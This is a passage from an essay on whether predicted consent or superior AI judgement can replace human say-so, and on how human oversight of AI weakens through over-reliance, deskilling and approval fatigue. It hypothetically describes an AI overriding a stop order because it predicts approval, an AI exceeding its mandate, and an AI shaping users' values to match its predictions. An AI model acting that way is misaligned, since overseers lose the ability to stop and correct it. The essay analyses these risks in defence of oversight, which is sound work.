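Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, describe a widely accepted order for medical decisions. Patients who can decide for themselves do so. For those who can't, doctors and surrogates should follow wishes the patient expressed earlier, then what the patient would probably have wanted, and finally the patient's best interests. Even a highly accurate prediction therefore ranks below an advance directive, a document in which people state their wishes before they lose the ability to decide. One reason is that a directive is better evidence of what the patient wants. Another is that directives are "performative, not merely evidentiary", as the philosophers Allen Buchanan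 and Dan Brock wrote. Writing a directive informs other people of the patient's wishes, but it also changes what they may do, as signing a contract does.

Suppose an AI correctly predicts that a patient would agree to an operation. The patient is awake in the next room, but the surgeon sedates and operates on them without asking. Even if the patient later confirms that they would have said yes, most people would think the surgeon had wronged them.

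The point is clearer when a patient refuses. Suppose 98% of patients in this position want the operation, but one patient in ten says the opposite of what they want. Of 1,000 patients, 980 want the operation and 98 of those refuse it, while 20 do not want it and 18 of those refuse it. So 84% of the patients who refuse want the operation. If a refusal were only evidence of what the patient wants, the surgeon should usually ignore it. But in ordinary medical ethics the surgeon must respect a competent patient's refusal, so a refusal must be more than evidence.

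The same reasoning applies when someone orders an AI to stop. An AI that treated the order only as evidence might conclude that its overseer would probably approve of its plan after thinking about it more, and so carry on. An overseer can't rely on the right to stop an AI if the AI can override the order based on such a prediction.

Someone could reply that we require consent only because surgeons make mistakes and some would abuse the power to act without it. If so, a person's say-so would matter less if predictors became reliable enough. The surgeon whose prediction was right seems to be a counterexample, since there was no mistake and the patient wanted the operation. But we formed our intuitions about such cases in a world without perfect predictors, and they may be unreliable in a world that has them.

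Asking for consent is not always necessary. A doctor may treat an unconscious patient in an emergency, and a close friend may take a biscuit without asking. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes actual consent, which can be express or tacit, from hypothetical consent, which includes what someone would have agreed to if asked. Accurately predicting a person's answer shows only hypothetical consent. That may be enough to keep their life in line with their values, but it does not give them the final say. Having the final say matters most when the stakes are high and the person is available to answer.

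People can also authorise the use of predictions about what they want. Shalowitz and colleagues suggest letting patients state in advance whether they would want a surrogate or a predictor to guide their treatment. Earp and colleagues discuss a proposal for AI to draft an advance directive, which the person would correct and approve while still able to. Similarly, the user of an AI assistant could approve a general policy and keep the power to withdraw it. This would save most of the effort that Steiner wants to save without removing the user's authority.

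Surrogates seem to want a similar arrangement. In interviews for *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported the idea of predictors, but a major theme was that surrogates should determine how treatment decisions are made. (Individual consent covers a person's own body and property. Decisions that bind everyone need some form of collective authority as well.)

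### When people's answers conflict or change

Predicting people's answers exactly would not be enough to determine what they want when those answers depend on how the options are framed. In a 1981 experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a disease expected to kill 600 people. When one programme would "save" 200 people for certain, 72% of participants preferred it to a gamble with the same expected result. When the same programme meant that 400 people would "die", only 22% preferred it.

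Someone has to choose which wording counts, or how to combine the answers, and that choice is a value judgement. Bridgers would let people discuss the conflict and reconsider. Steiner would have the AI learn values that are robust to such differences, but someone must still decide what counts as robust. One workable compromise is to let an AI act alone only on conclusions that hold under every reasonable wording, and to have people decide the others with the different wordings shown side by side.

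Simple inconsistency needs different treatment. Participants in the study by Park and colleagues changed about one in five of their answers when asked the same questions two weeks later. Some were probably careless, and others may have been torn. Asking again would help with carelessness, but someone who is torn may have no settled preference for an AI to discover, and may form one only by making the decision.

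Values also change for good reasons. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which most patients' wishes about end-of-life care were stable, but about 30% of patients changed theirs unpredictably. A predictor based on old answers will miss such changes unless someone keeps asking. Even if an AI could foresee them, it is unclear whether it should act on them early. Suppose it correctly predicts that a young woman devoted to her career will wish in ten years that she had moved closer to her parents. It can tell her so, but moving her now would override her current values in favor of ones she does not yet hold.

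The hardest case is an AI that itself changes people's values. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 124 participants judged 20 moral dilemmas on their own, then discussed them a week later with a version of GPT-4o that argued either from moral rules or from consequences. Each group moved towards its AI's principles. Immediately afterwards, the groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in how far they favoured rules and by 0.98 in how far they favoured consequences. Two weeks later, the differences were still 0.53 and 0.73.

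Some participants may have remembered their earlier answers without changing their values, because the dilemmas were the same each time. But in a second experiment, the effect extended to opinions about public policies. An AI may not need a consistent position to influence people. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023) found that ChatGPT argued for sacrificing one life to save five in some conversations and against it in others, and swayed users toward whichever side it argued.

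Influence on what people say may not extend to what they do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants rated AI advisers as more trustworthy and convincing than human ones, but decisions about donating money did not differ significantly among participants advised by an AI, those advised by a person and those given no advice.

If AI does shape values, accuracy becomes a misleading measure, because an AI can improve its score by persuading people to want what it predicted. Testers would need to compare its users with similar people who had not talked to it. The committee that Bridgers describes faces the same risk, because an AI that drafts the constitution and challenges criticisms of it can also influence the members' views. A committee could reduce this risk by recording its members' views before the AI joins the discussion, and by using different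 AI systems to draft and to criticise.

Friends and books change people's values too, so not all influence is objectionable. One reasonable test is whether people still endorse the change after learning how it came about. But the AI may have influenced that judgement as well, so the test works best when people can discuss the change with others who have not used the same system.

### What experiments can and cannot settle

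Researchers could test self-knowledge directly. Participants would give an AI as much information about themselves as they were willing to share. The AI and the participants would then separately predict the participants' choices in situations they had not yet faced, such as the first use of a new technology. A year or more later, the participants would make the real choices, with time to think. The AI would have no contact with them in between.

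If the AI's predictions were better than the participants' own, even in new situations and with real stakes, people would no longer know their values best in those areas. If its predictions were better only on familiar questions, asking people would still improve decisions about new ones.

For familiar survey questions, that could happen within a few years. *Synthetic Personalities* reports that the best simulation in an earlier version of the study by Park and colleagues reached 86% of people's own consistency. The best simulation in the latest version reached 92%, although changes in method may explain part of the increase. Predictions of individual behaviour show less sign of progress. More personal information did not improve predictions in the economic games, and newer models did only modestly better in the tests by Wang and colleagues.

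No such experiment can test value authority, because researchers would score the AI's predictions against people's choices, which assumes that people set the standard. Experiments also cannot show whether say-so matters. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* points out that the rule for surrogates combines the factual question of what the patient would have decided with the moral claim that the answer should determine the treatment. A better predictor helps answer only the factual question. Surveys can show how many people would object to an AI that acted on correct predictions without asking them, but not whether they would be right to object.

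An oversight scheme can still require people's actual consent, even as predictions of what they would say improve. That requirement would end only if someone decided to drop it, and the pressure to do so will grow as asking people seems to change fewer outcomes.

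## Whether legitimate decisions need human decision-makers

A law binds even the people who voted against it, so its legitimacy cannot come from each person's consent. Somebody must have the right to decide for everyone. If deciding well were enough to confer that right, an AI that made better decisions than any parliament would have it.

Suppose 200 fishing boats share a stretch of coast, and an AI estimates the number of remaining fish more accurately than any scientist or elected council. If the boats kept to its recommended quotas, they would catch more over the years and the fish would survive. The council could treat the quotas as advice, or let the AI set them and have the coastguard enforce them.

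### Why good decisions may not confer authority

The philosopher David Estlund accepts that some people know better than others what a government should do. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he replies to those people, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He calls it the expert/boss fallacy to infer authority from expertise. The AI's knowledge gives the council an excellent reason to listen to it, but does not by itself oblige the boat owners to obey.

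Estlund defends democracy partly because he thinks it produces better results than chance would. But he also holds that a claim to rule must be acceptable from every reasonable point of view among the people it binds, and reasonable people disagree about who is wise enough to rule. An AI could settle some of that disagreement, because anyone can compare its forecasts of fish numbers with later counts, but those counts can't show how to divide the catch between family boats and a large company.

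John Rawls was concerned with the reasons behind decisions. He argued that political power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can endorse, and that those who use the power must justify it with reasons citizens can follow, which he called public reason. "The stock has fallen by a third and needs two years to recover" is a reason of this kind. "The model's output is 412 tonnes" is not, even if 412 tonnes is exactly right. (Rawls had basic rights and constitutional questions in mind rather than fishing quotas, but the difference between the two answers is the same.)

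Philip Pettit defines freedom as the absence of domination, meaning that nobody has uncontrolled power to interfere in your life. A slave whose master never interferes is still not free, because the master could change his mind. Similarly, boat owners who could not challenge or remove an AI that set their quotas would depend on its goodwill, however generous the quotas were.

None of these arguments requires a person to make each decision. An AI could in principle satisfy all three if voters had given it a limited task, could understand its explanations of its decisions, and could overrule it. Jürgen Habermas comes closer to requiring human decision-makers, because he thinks legitimate law must come from discussion among free and equal citizens. On his view, a quota set by an AI would not be fully legitimate even if every citizen understood and approved of it afterwards.

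### The case for obeying a better judge

Joseph Raz offers the best argument for giving the AI authority. He thinks authority exists to serve the people under it, and that it is legitimate when following its directions helps them act on the reasons they already have better than following their own judgement would. Every boat owner already has reason to keep the fish from dying out. If the AI's quotas help them do that better than their own estimates would, they should follow the quotas.

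Raz also explains why advice is not always enough. Suppose a boat owner judges the safe catch correctly in six years out of ten and the AI does so in nine. If she follows the AI only when she agrees with it, she does what she would have done anyway and is still right in only six years. She benefits from the AI's better judgement only if she also follows it when she thinks it is wrong.

She can do this without understanding the AI's reasoning, just as a patient can sensibly take a drug without knowing how it works. She only needs evidence that following the AI has gone well. This also gives Raz an answer to Estlund. An owner who ignores the quota harms everyone else who fishes there, which makes it easier to justify forcing her to comply.

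But Raz limits this argument to matters where deciding correctly is more important than deciding for oneself. Few people would let an authority choose whom they married, even if it chose better. Government may be another matter where deciding for oneself is more important, as Dario Amodei's position in the handover dispute implies. A supporter of AI authority would have to show that it is not, or that the AI's decisions are so much better that people should give up some self-government to get them.

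### Rost's argument about comparable understanding

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that all these theories assume rulers and ruled have roughly comparable understanding. Rawls's citizens must be able to understand the reasons they hear, Pettit's to recognise an abuse of power so they can challenge it, and Raz's to tell whether obedience has served them well. The theorists never needed to state this assumption, because every government so far has consisted of people.

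Rost distinguishes between reasoning that people cannot see and reasoning that they could not follow even if they saw all of it. COMPAS, a program that some American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, is an example of the first kind, because it is a simple statistical model whose developer treats its workings as a trade secret. Disclosure would solve that problem, but it would not help if an AI's decisions depended on reasoning beyond any human mind. Rost expects such reasoning from an AI that governs better than people because it thinks in ways they cannot.

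This also weakens Raz's argument. To check the AI's record, the boat owners would have to know what would have happened under different quotas. If the stock collapsed, the AI might say that any other policy would have destroyed it sooner, and perhaps nobody else could tell whether that was true. The AI could also influence the statistics by which people judge it. It might even be the only one able to tell whether those statistics measure anything important, in which case people would need its help to decide whether to trust the AI.

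Several checks on power could then fail together. A central bank may explain its reasoning poorly, but legislators can still question its governor, look at inflation and appoint someone else. Rost argues that when an AI is far more capable than its overseers, each of these checks depends on the same ability to evaluate what the AI has done. Suppose each of three checks misses a serious abuse one time in ten. All three would miss it one time in 1,000 if their failures were independent, but one time in ten if they always failed on the same cases.

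The argument counts against human oversight as much as against AI rule. If citizens cannot follow the AI's reasons for a law, the minister who signs it probably cannot either, and so cannot explain the law to citizens. Putting a person formally in charge would not make the decision legitimate by Rawls's or Pettit's standards, although it would leave someone with the legal power to stop it.

Rost considers the objection that he has rigged his tests by applying theories about people to something he defines as beyond people. He replies that the same tests give mixed results for existing institutions. Central banks do fairly well on accountability, for example, while emergency powers make decisions harder to correct and reverse. These results show that the tests can distinguish between human institutions, but not that they are the right tests for an AI, and Rost accepts that some failures may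 reveal a limit of the theories. He thinks the problems raised by Rawls's and Pettit's theories need new theory, whereas better institutions might solve others, such as reliance on a single AI.

A more serious weakness is the assumption that better decisions must rest on reasoning people cannot follow. People can often understand an argument that they could never have found. Much of an AI's advantage may also come from speed and from reading everything relevant, in which case a person could follow any given step. The boat owners could then demand that the AI use only reasons they can check, and accept somewhat worse quotas in return. How much worse decisions would be under such a rule is an empirical question, and the answer probably differs a lot between subjects.

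Limits on the AI's task could also weaken over time, even if each one was sound at first. Rost describes how a legislature that saw the AI succeed with fish might give it forests, then water, each time by a proper vote. In a crisis, the AI might exceed its mandate, and if it succeeded, people would be inclined to approve afterwards. The Romans limited their dictators to six-month terms, and Cincinnatus resigned after sixteen days, but he was surrounded by people who could have punished him for staying. Compulsory votes on whether to renew an AI's powers would be a modern equivalent, but they would work only while there was still a functioning alternative to the AI.

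### Whether people accept AI decisions as fair

Philosophers disagree about what makes a decision legitimate, but researchers can measure whether people consider it legitimate. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) showed 1,710 Americans a story about a man who lost a legal decision on a refund, bail or a prison sentence. The decision-maker was a person in some versions and an algorithm in others, and the researchers described both as highly accurate.

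On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the algorithm's procedure 0.47 points less fair on average than the human's. Giving the man a hearing raised ratings by 0.30 points, and making the decision easy to understand raised them by 0.31, whether a human or the algorithm decided. An AI court that offered both could therefore seem as fair as a human court that offered neither. In the hearing, the man spoke to a computer that transcribed his words, so people evidently valued being able to speak even when no person was listening.

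In an exploratory analysis, beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness explained more of the gap than beliefs about whether the judge understood the man or let him have his say. The researchers suggest that the gap could shrink or disappear once there is good evidence that algorithms are more accurate. However, people who dislike robot judges may call them inaccurate to justify the dislike.

A newer experiment varied accuracy directly. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, asked 1,919 American job seekers to choose between pairs of hiring systems. Each person made eight choices. The systems differed at random in who decided, how many qualified applicants they wrongly rejected, and what protection they offered:

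| Change to the hiring system | Increase in the chance that people chose it, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a person decides, instead of AI deciding alone | 28.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| AI screens applicants and a person decides among those who pass, instead of AI deciding alone | 25.7 |
| A person reviews a rejection on request | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 |
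| Applicants get a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| An independent auditor checks for bias | 6.8 |

Having a person involved mattered to job seekers about as much as a large reduction in errors. Better accuracy can make an AI system much more attractive, but it did not remove the preference for people. Even when systems wrongly rejected only 10% of qualified applicants, having a human decision-maker raised a system's chance of being chosen by 28.5 percentage points. This suggests that perceived accuracy is not the only reason people want human judges, unless the job seekers didn't believe the error rates they saw.

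People did not value the right to appeal more at a 30% error rate than at 10%, even though three times as many qualified applicants would be wrongly rejected. If they wanted appeals only to correct mistakes, they should have valued them more at the higher rate. Wang and colleagues suggest that people may partly value the right itself, as a sign of respect. They also suggest that applicants may doubt that appeals work in a system that makes so many mistakes. The evidence is limited because the participants were recruited online and chose between imaginary employers.

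Unfortunately, people seem to care more about whether a person is present than about what that person does. In the job-seeker experiment, a person who chose only among applicants the AI had passed, and never saw those it rejected, was worth about 90% as much as one who decided every case. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in two experiments with 7,651 participants. A judge who consulted an algorithm but kept the final say seemed as fair as a judge working alone, even when the judge's scrutiny was minimal. The human–AI gap in perceived fairness closed completely for White and conservative participants but only partly for Black liberals.

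The researchers warn of "human-washing", in which token human oversight makes a flawed algorithm look legitimate. Organisations would be most tempted to do this where AI was much better than its overseers, since they could satisfy the public by adding a person who changed nothing. Public opinion may therefore keep humans in the role without ensuring that their oversight is useful.

AI can also make human decisions easier to accept. Fulay (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, used an AI interviewer to collect people's experiences of policy issues. In an experiment with 181 participants, seeing these experiences alongside predicted support for each policy made people regard decisions as more legitimate, even though every participant saw decisions they disagreed with. Such a tool could help a council explain its quotas to the boat owners who lose out, but a government could also use it to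 win acceptance without giving the people who lose out any more influence.

Experience with AI has not so far made people more willing to let it decide. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) surveyed representative samples of about 1,500 Swiss adults before and after the launch of ChatGPT. Between early 2022 and summer 2023, the share of answers calling AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 23% to 30% across a range of decisions, and support for leaving decisions entirely to people rose from 18% to 26%. The surveys can't show that ChatGPT caused the change, and AI has improved enormously since, but they do show that acceptance does not simply rise as AI gets better. Most respondents also did not want AI kept out altogether. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a 2020 German experiment with a consistent result, in which participants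 considered fully automated government decisions illegitimate but were more accepting of AI that supported officials.

Whether people accept a decision procedure is evidence about its legitimacy but not proof, because they can accept a rigged procedure without knowing it is rigged, or reject a fair one out of prejudice.

### What the law reserves to people

European law gives a right to the person affected and places a duty on the organisations involved. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly serious effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of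 view and contest the decision.

The word "solely" matters because an organisation might try to escape the rule by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. Under guidance from European data protection authorities, the review must be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. Neither the guidance nor the ruling specifies how much independent judgement a reviewer must exercise when the software is usually right.

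Article 14 of the AI Act instead requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while the systems are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, guard against trusting it too much, disregard its output and stop it. Organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. High-risk systems include recruitment software.

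These duties do not apply yet. They were due to begin in August 2026 for uses such as recruitment, but an EU amendment that took effect in July postponed them until 2 December 2027, as The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For AI that forms part of regulated products, such as medical devices, they will now begin on 2 August 2028. The requirement remains, but the delay shows that legislators can alter a legal right to human oversight when compliance looks too difficult or expensive.

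The AI Act's oversight rules also do not give people a right to a human decision. An applicant whose employer has a trained overseer may still be unable to make that overseer review their case. Wang and colleagues point out that New York City's rules are weaker still. Employers there must commission bias audits of hiring software and tell applicants how to request an alternative process, but they do not have to provide one.

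American courts have distinguished between advice and decisions. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consult the risk-assessment software COMPAS when sentencing, as long as they were warned about its limitations and it did not determine the sentence. Rost thinks this works when a judge can still form an independent opinion. If the software were far better than the judge, and everyone knew it, its advice might in effect decide nearly every case, even though the law had not changed.

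### Accountability and misplaced blame

One reason to want a person in charge is that somebody should answer for mistakes. Rost borrows a three-part scheme of accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens: others can see what the decision-maker did, the decision-maker has to justify it, and the decision-maker faces consequences for bad decisions. An AI can keep excellent records and offer justifications, but a fine or a prison sentence doesn't affect it the way it affects an official.

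This argument supports making someone answerable for the system, which doesn't require a person to decide each case. The law already holds companies liable for defective products that no employee inspected individually. A council that let an AI set fishing quotas could pay compensation for the AI's mistakes, withdraw the AI's powers and lose the next election. Accountability may even be stronger if it rests with whoever chose the system and profits from it, because they can change the system.

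Naming an individual overseer can protect the company or the technology from blame, because the blame falls on the nearest human operator instead. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the front of a car, which crumples to protect the passengers.

In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. Its software had detected her more than five seconds earlier but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the car's own emergency braking during automated driving. Prosecutors charged the safety driver but not Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. She could have braked, and investigators found that she had been watching a television show on her phone. But she had no say in how the software worked or in Uber's decision to put only one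 person in the car.

Someone who oversees a stronger AI could be in a worse position, because they may pay full attention and still miss the error. In an opinion piece, *AI's human in the loop means you*, McClune (2026) complains that the AI Act requires someone with the power to override a system, but that nobody says exactly who that is, and that workplaces penalise people for using the power. Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, also reports that human oversight policies often fail to prevent harm or to make accountability as clear as regulators expect.

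It would be fairer to blame overseers only for what they could reasonably have noticed and prevented, and to hold the organisation responsible for the rest. An organisation that can pass the blame to its overseers may be content with powerless ones, so holding it responsible would also give it a reason to find out whether they can do the job.

### Whether institutions will go on needing people

All these rights depend on institutions that respect them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Governments need workers to pay taxes, officials to carry out policies, and soldiers and police who will obey orders. Companies need employees and customers. If AI did most of this work, people could gradually lose influence without any AI rebelling or anyone deciding to exclude them.

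Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI to states that live on oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens. Suppose taxes on people's work provide 60% of a government's income. A year-long general strike would cost it most of its budget. If AI companies provided nearly all the revenue and work taxes only 5%, the government could ignore the strike. Automated police would remove another check, because rulers have sometimes fallen when their own forces refused to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues treat compulsory human oversight as a stopgap because it does not restore institutions' dependence on people, which gave institutions a reason to listen to them.

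Formal authority can survive without power. Every British law needs the monarch's assent, but no monarch has refused it since 1708. Voters could end up in a similar position, approving programmes that AI systems wrote, carried out and evaluated. However, British monarchs lost much of their power in a civil war and a revolution, to opponents who wanted it, and not just because other people were more competent.

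*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a forum essay, disputes that people as a whole would lose power if AI systems were aligned. It argues that even if wages disappeared, people would still own companies and could tax AI's earnings. The heads of governments and AI companies would be few enough to coordinate, and truthful AI advisers could warn them if they were about to lose control. The essay therefore argues that extreme concentration of power among a few people is much more likely than everyone losing power. It adds that giving decisions to aligned AI might be very good, because people are often selfish and incompetent.

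That reply is fairly persuasive that people would remain in charge, but it does little to show that their decisions would be legitimate. If a few dozen people ruled through AI and no longer needed anyone else's work, the decision-makers would be human, but everyone else would still live under what Pettit calls domination. The essay acknowledges this danger. Ownership and taxation also depend on enforcement by the state, which Kulveit and colleagues think will become less reliable.

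Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that these scenarios leave out resistance. He thinks they follow trends in technology and assume that society will slide towards disaster without serious opposition. People interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, sometimes before the change they fear has arrived. The fall in Swiss acceptance of AI is a small sign that people do not simply get used to it, although disapproval in a survey is far from organised opposition.

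Jedlička does not claim that resistance would succeed, and its chances would depend heavily on timing. While governments still depend on people's work, voters and unions can demand rights that would be much harder to win later, such as regular votes on whether AI systems keep their powers, or courts with the staff and money to investigate those systems. If they wait until the loss of influence is obvious, they may have little left to bargain with. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues the opposite, that slow change will give people time to understand the problem and better AI to help solve it. Which view is right depends partly on whether people notice their loss of influence while they can still act.

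Some signs that people are losing their say in government can be measured. Researchers could track how much government revenue comes from people's work, how often a human refusal changes what an AI system does, and whether any legislature has taken back a power it had given to AI. They could also audit officials' understanding of AI-assisted decisions, as Bodkin and colleagues propose for AI-assisted research. If revenue from work was falling, refusals no longer changed anything and officials could not explain what they had approved, people might have very little say even if they still held every office.

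## How working conditions weaken human overseers

An official who cannot explain a decision they approved may have lacked the ability to understand it, or they may have been tired, rushed, out of practice or persuaded by the AI. Most tests of human advantages use rested people with a clear task and enough time. Overseers work all day with a system that is usually right, and much of what they read about its work comes from the system itself. An advantage found in a test may therefore be much smaller in daily work.

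### Over-reliance

The fact-checkers and online raters who did worse after seeing an AI's wrong answers were mostly members of the public, but doctors make the same mistake. In a randomised trial published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026, 48 physicians classified heart sounds with the help of an AI while researchers lowered its reliability from 90% to 60%, then 50%, then 0%. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) reports that the physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only six of them (12.5%) mentioned unprompted that the AI had got worse, and only 37.5% said so when asked directly.

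Accuracy would have fallen somewhat even without over-reliance, because the physicians lost the help of an AI that had been right nine times out of ten. Their failure to notice that the AI had deteriorated is more worrying. Every answer it gave in the last stage was wrong, so physicians who were right 58% of the time must have rejected more than half of its answers, yet most of them did not report the change.

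One group had to form their own view before seeing the AI's answer, a technique called cognitive forcing. This did not improve their performance, and in the last stage they were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The trial was small, tested a single skill and made the AI fail more abruptly than most real systems do, and 38% of the participants were still in training. The result is discouraging for a popular remedy, but it doesn't show that judging first is harmful.

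The trial tested whether people are harder to sway if they make a judgement before seeing the AI's answer. Recording these first judgements can still be worthwhile because the organisation can compare them with the AI's answers, even if people soon change their minds.

Experience gives some protection against wrong AI suggestions. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) reviews an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The least experienced gave the correct rating 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. The size of the effect in practice is uncertain because researchers had made up the suggestions, and 12 of the 40 in the main test were wrong, far more than a hospital would tolerate.

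People also miss things because an AI has not flagged them. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI had missed, their median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. An overseer in this position catches fewer of the AI's misses than one who never sees its output.

Training people about AI and explaining its answers have not solved the problem either. Sánchez reports a trial in which 44 physicians had all taken a 20-hour course on AI, and those who received faulty advice from a language model still reasoned less accurately than those who received sound advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes an older study of deliberately biased AI, in which clinicians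 were right 61.7% of the time when they saw only the AI's predictions and 63.9% when they also saw explanations. The difference was not statistically significant.

It may be unreasonable to expect one person to notice that a system has deteriorated. Hundreds of American hospitals used a program meant to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors saw its alerts one patient at a time. Sánchez reports that when researchers later checked the program against 38,455 hospital stays, it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false alarms.

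Suppose an AI's error rate doubles from 5% to 10%. Someone would need to learn the true outcome of about 150 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting the change, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. A doctor might need months to see that many cases, while a large hospital group could collect them in a day. The paper on the heart-sound trial also recommends monitoring by organisations. This would catch a general decline in the AI's performance, but not a single disastrous error.

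### Loss of skill

Overseers who rely on an AI for long enough may lose the skill they need to check it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study of 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI to highlight suspicious tissue. All the doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In examinations done without the AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the centres introduced it, and in 22.4% in the three months after.

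The patients in the before and after groups differed in several ways, and the researchers could adjust only for differences they had measured. The researchers did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much doctors find. The rate at which doctors found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had an AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The measure was the share of patients in whom the doctor found a growth of at least five millimetres:

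| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the rise among less experienced doctors while they had the AI was statistically significant. The trial was too small to rule out moderate harm, because the confidence interval for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. These doctors also gained nothing from the AI while they had it, so they may never have depended on it much.

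Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using the AI in some of their examinations when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The loss may therefore be real but temporary. That would reassure a hospital that wanted to give up its AI, but it is less reassuring for oversight, because an overseer keeps working with the AI and has to catch its mistakes while doing so.

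Skills that people are still learning may be at greater risk. *Brainrot* (2026) describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin with 52 novice software engineers, in which those who had AI help ended up worse at understanding, reading and debugging code. They would need these skills to review an AI's code. An organisation could lose its future overseers this way even if its current experts kept their skills.

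Even a few minutes of AI help can make people perform worse once it is removed. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave online participants a series of fraction problems, with or without an AI assistant, then removed the assistant without warning. In their better-controlled experiment, with 585 people, those who had used the AI solved 71% of the last three problems, compared with 77% for those who had not. AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65%, and those who said they had mainly asked for hints solved 76%. These two groups had started out about equally good, but they chose how to use the AI, so other differences between them could explain the result. A quarter of an hour is also too short to show a permanent loss of skill.

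The way an AI assistant helps people can prevent much of the damage to their skills. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which unrestricted AI help made high-school students better at practice problems but worse on a later exam taken without AI. An AI tutor that guided students through the work largely avoided this harm.

In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) tried to change how people used an AI without restricting it. In an experiment with 704 participants practising fractions, some were regularly shown how much help they had requested and what this meant for their learning. The feedback roughly halved the odds of asking for a complete answer and raised the odds of a correct answer in the unaided test by about half, which would take someone from 60% right to about 69%. Others earned 10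 points for a correct answer with little or no help but only 1 point if they had asked for the full solution, and this reward had no detectable effect.

This may not work as well for a radiologist or a senior engineer. They could maintain their skills by regularly working without the AI, but that could lower the quality of their ordinary work. If a hospital made its doctors perform one examination in five without an AI to keep them competent, it would be giving some patients what it believed was worse care. Doctors could avoid this by practising on old cases with known outcomes, which would also show whether their skills were declining.

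### Volume and speed

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps and can ask its user for approval dozens or hundreds of times a day. Someone overseeing ten agents that each make 100 requests in an eight-hour day has about 29 seconds per request if they do nothing else. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people keep clicking but stop paying close attention.

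They argue that these jobs are too demanding for people even when there is time. To judge a request properly, an overseer has to know what the agent is trying to do, what it has already done and what could go wrong next, and has to understand the subject well enough to spot a mistake. The relevant information is spread across the agent's written reasoning, plans, tool use and messages to other agents. People cope by taking shortcuts. Experienced developers, for instance, assume that an agent will follow its plan, or that code is correct because it passes the automatic tests.

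Mitchell and colleagues sum up the problem as "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out that automation leaves people with the rare and difficult cases but takes away the routine work that kept them ready for them. More reliable AI makes this worse in one respect, because long runs of good work give people less reason to stay alert.

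People also miss targets more often when they are rare. In a 2005 laboratory experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching cluttered images for a target object missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. If an overseer handles 200 requests a day and one in a thousand is dangerous, they will receive a dangerous one about once a week.

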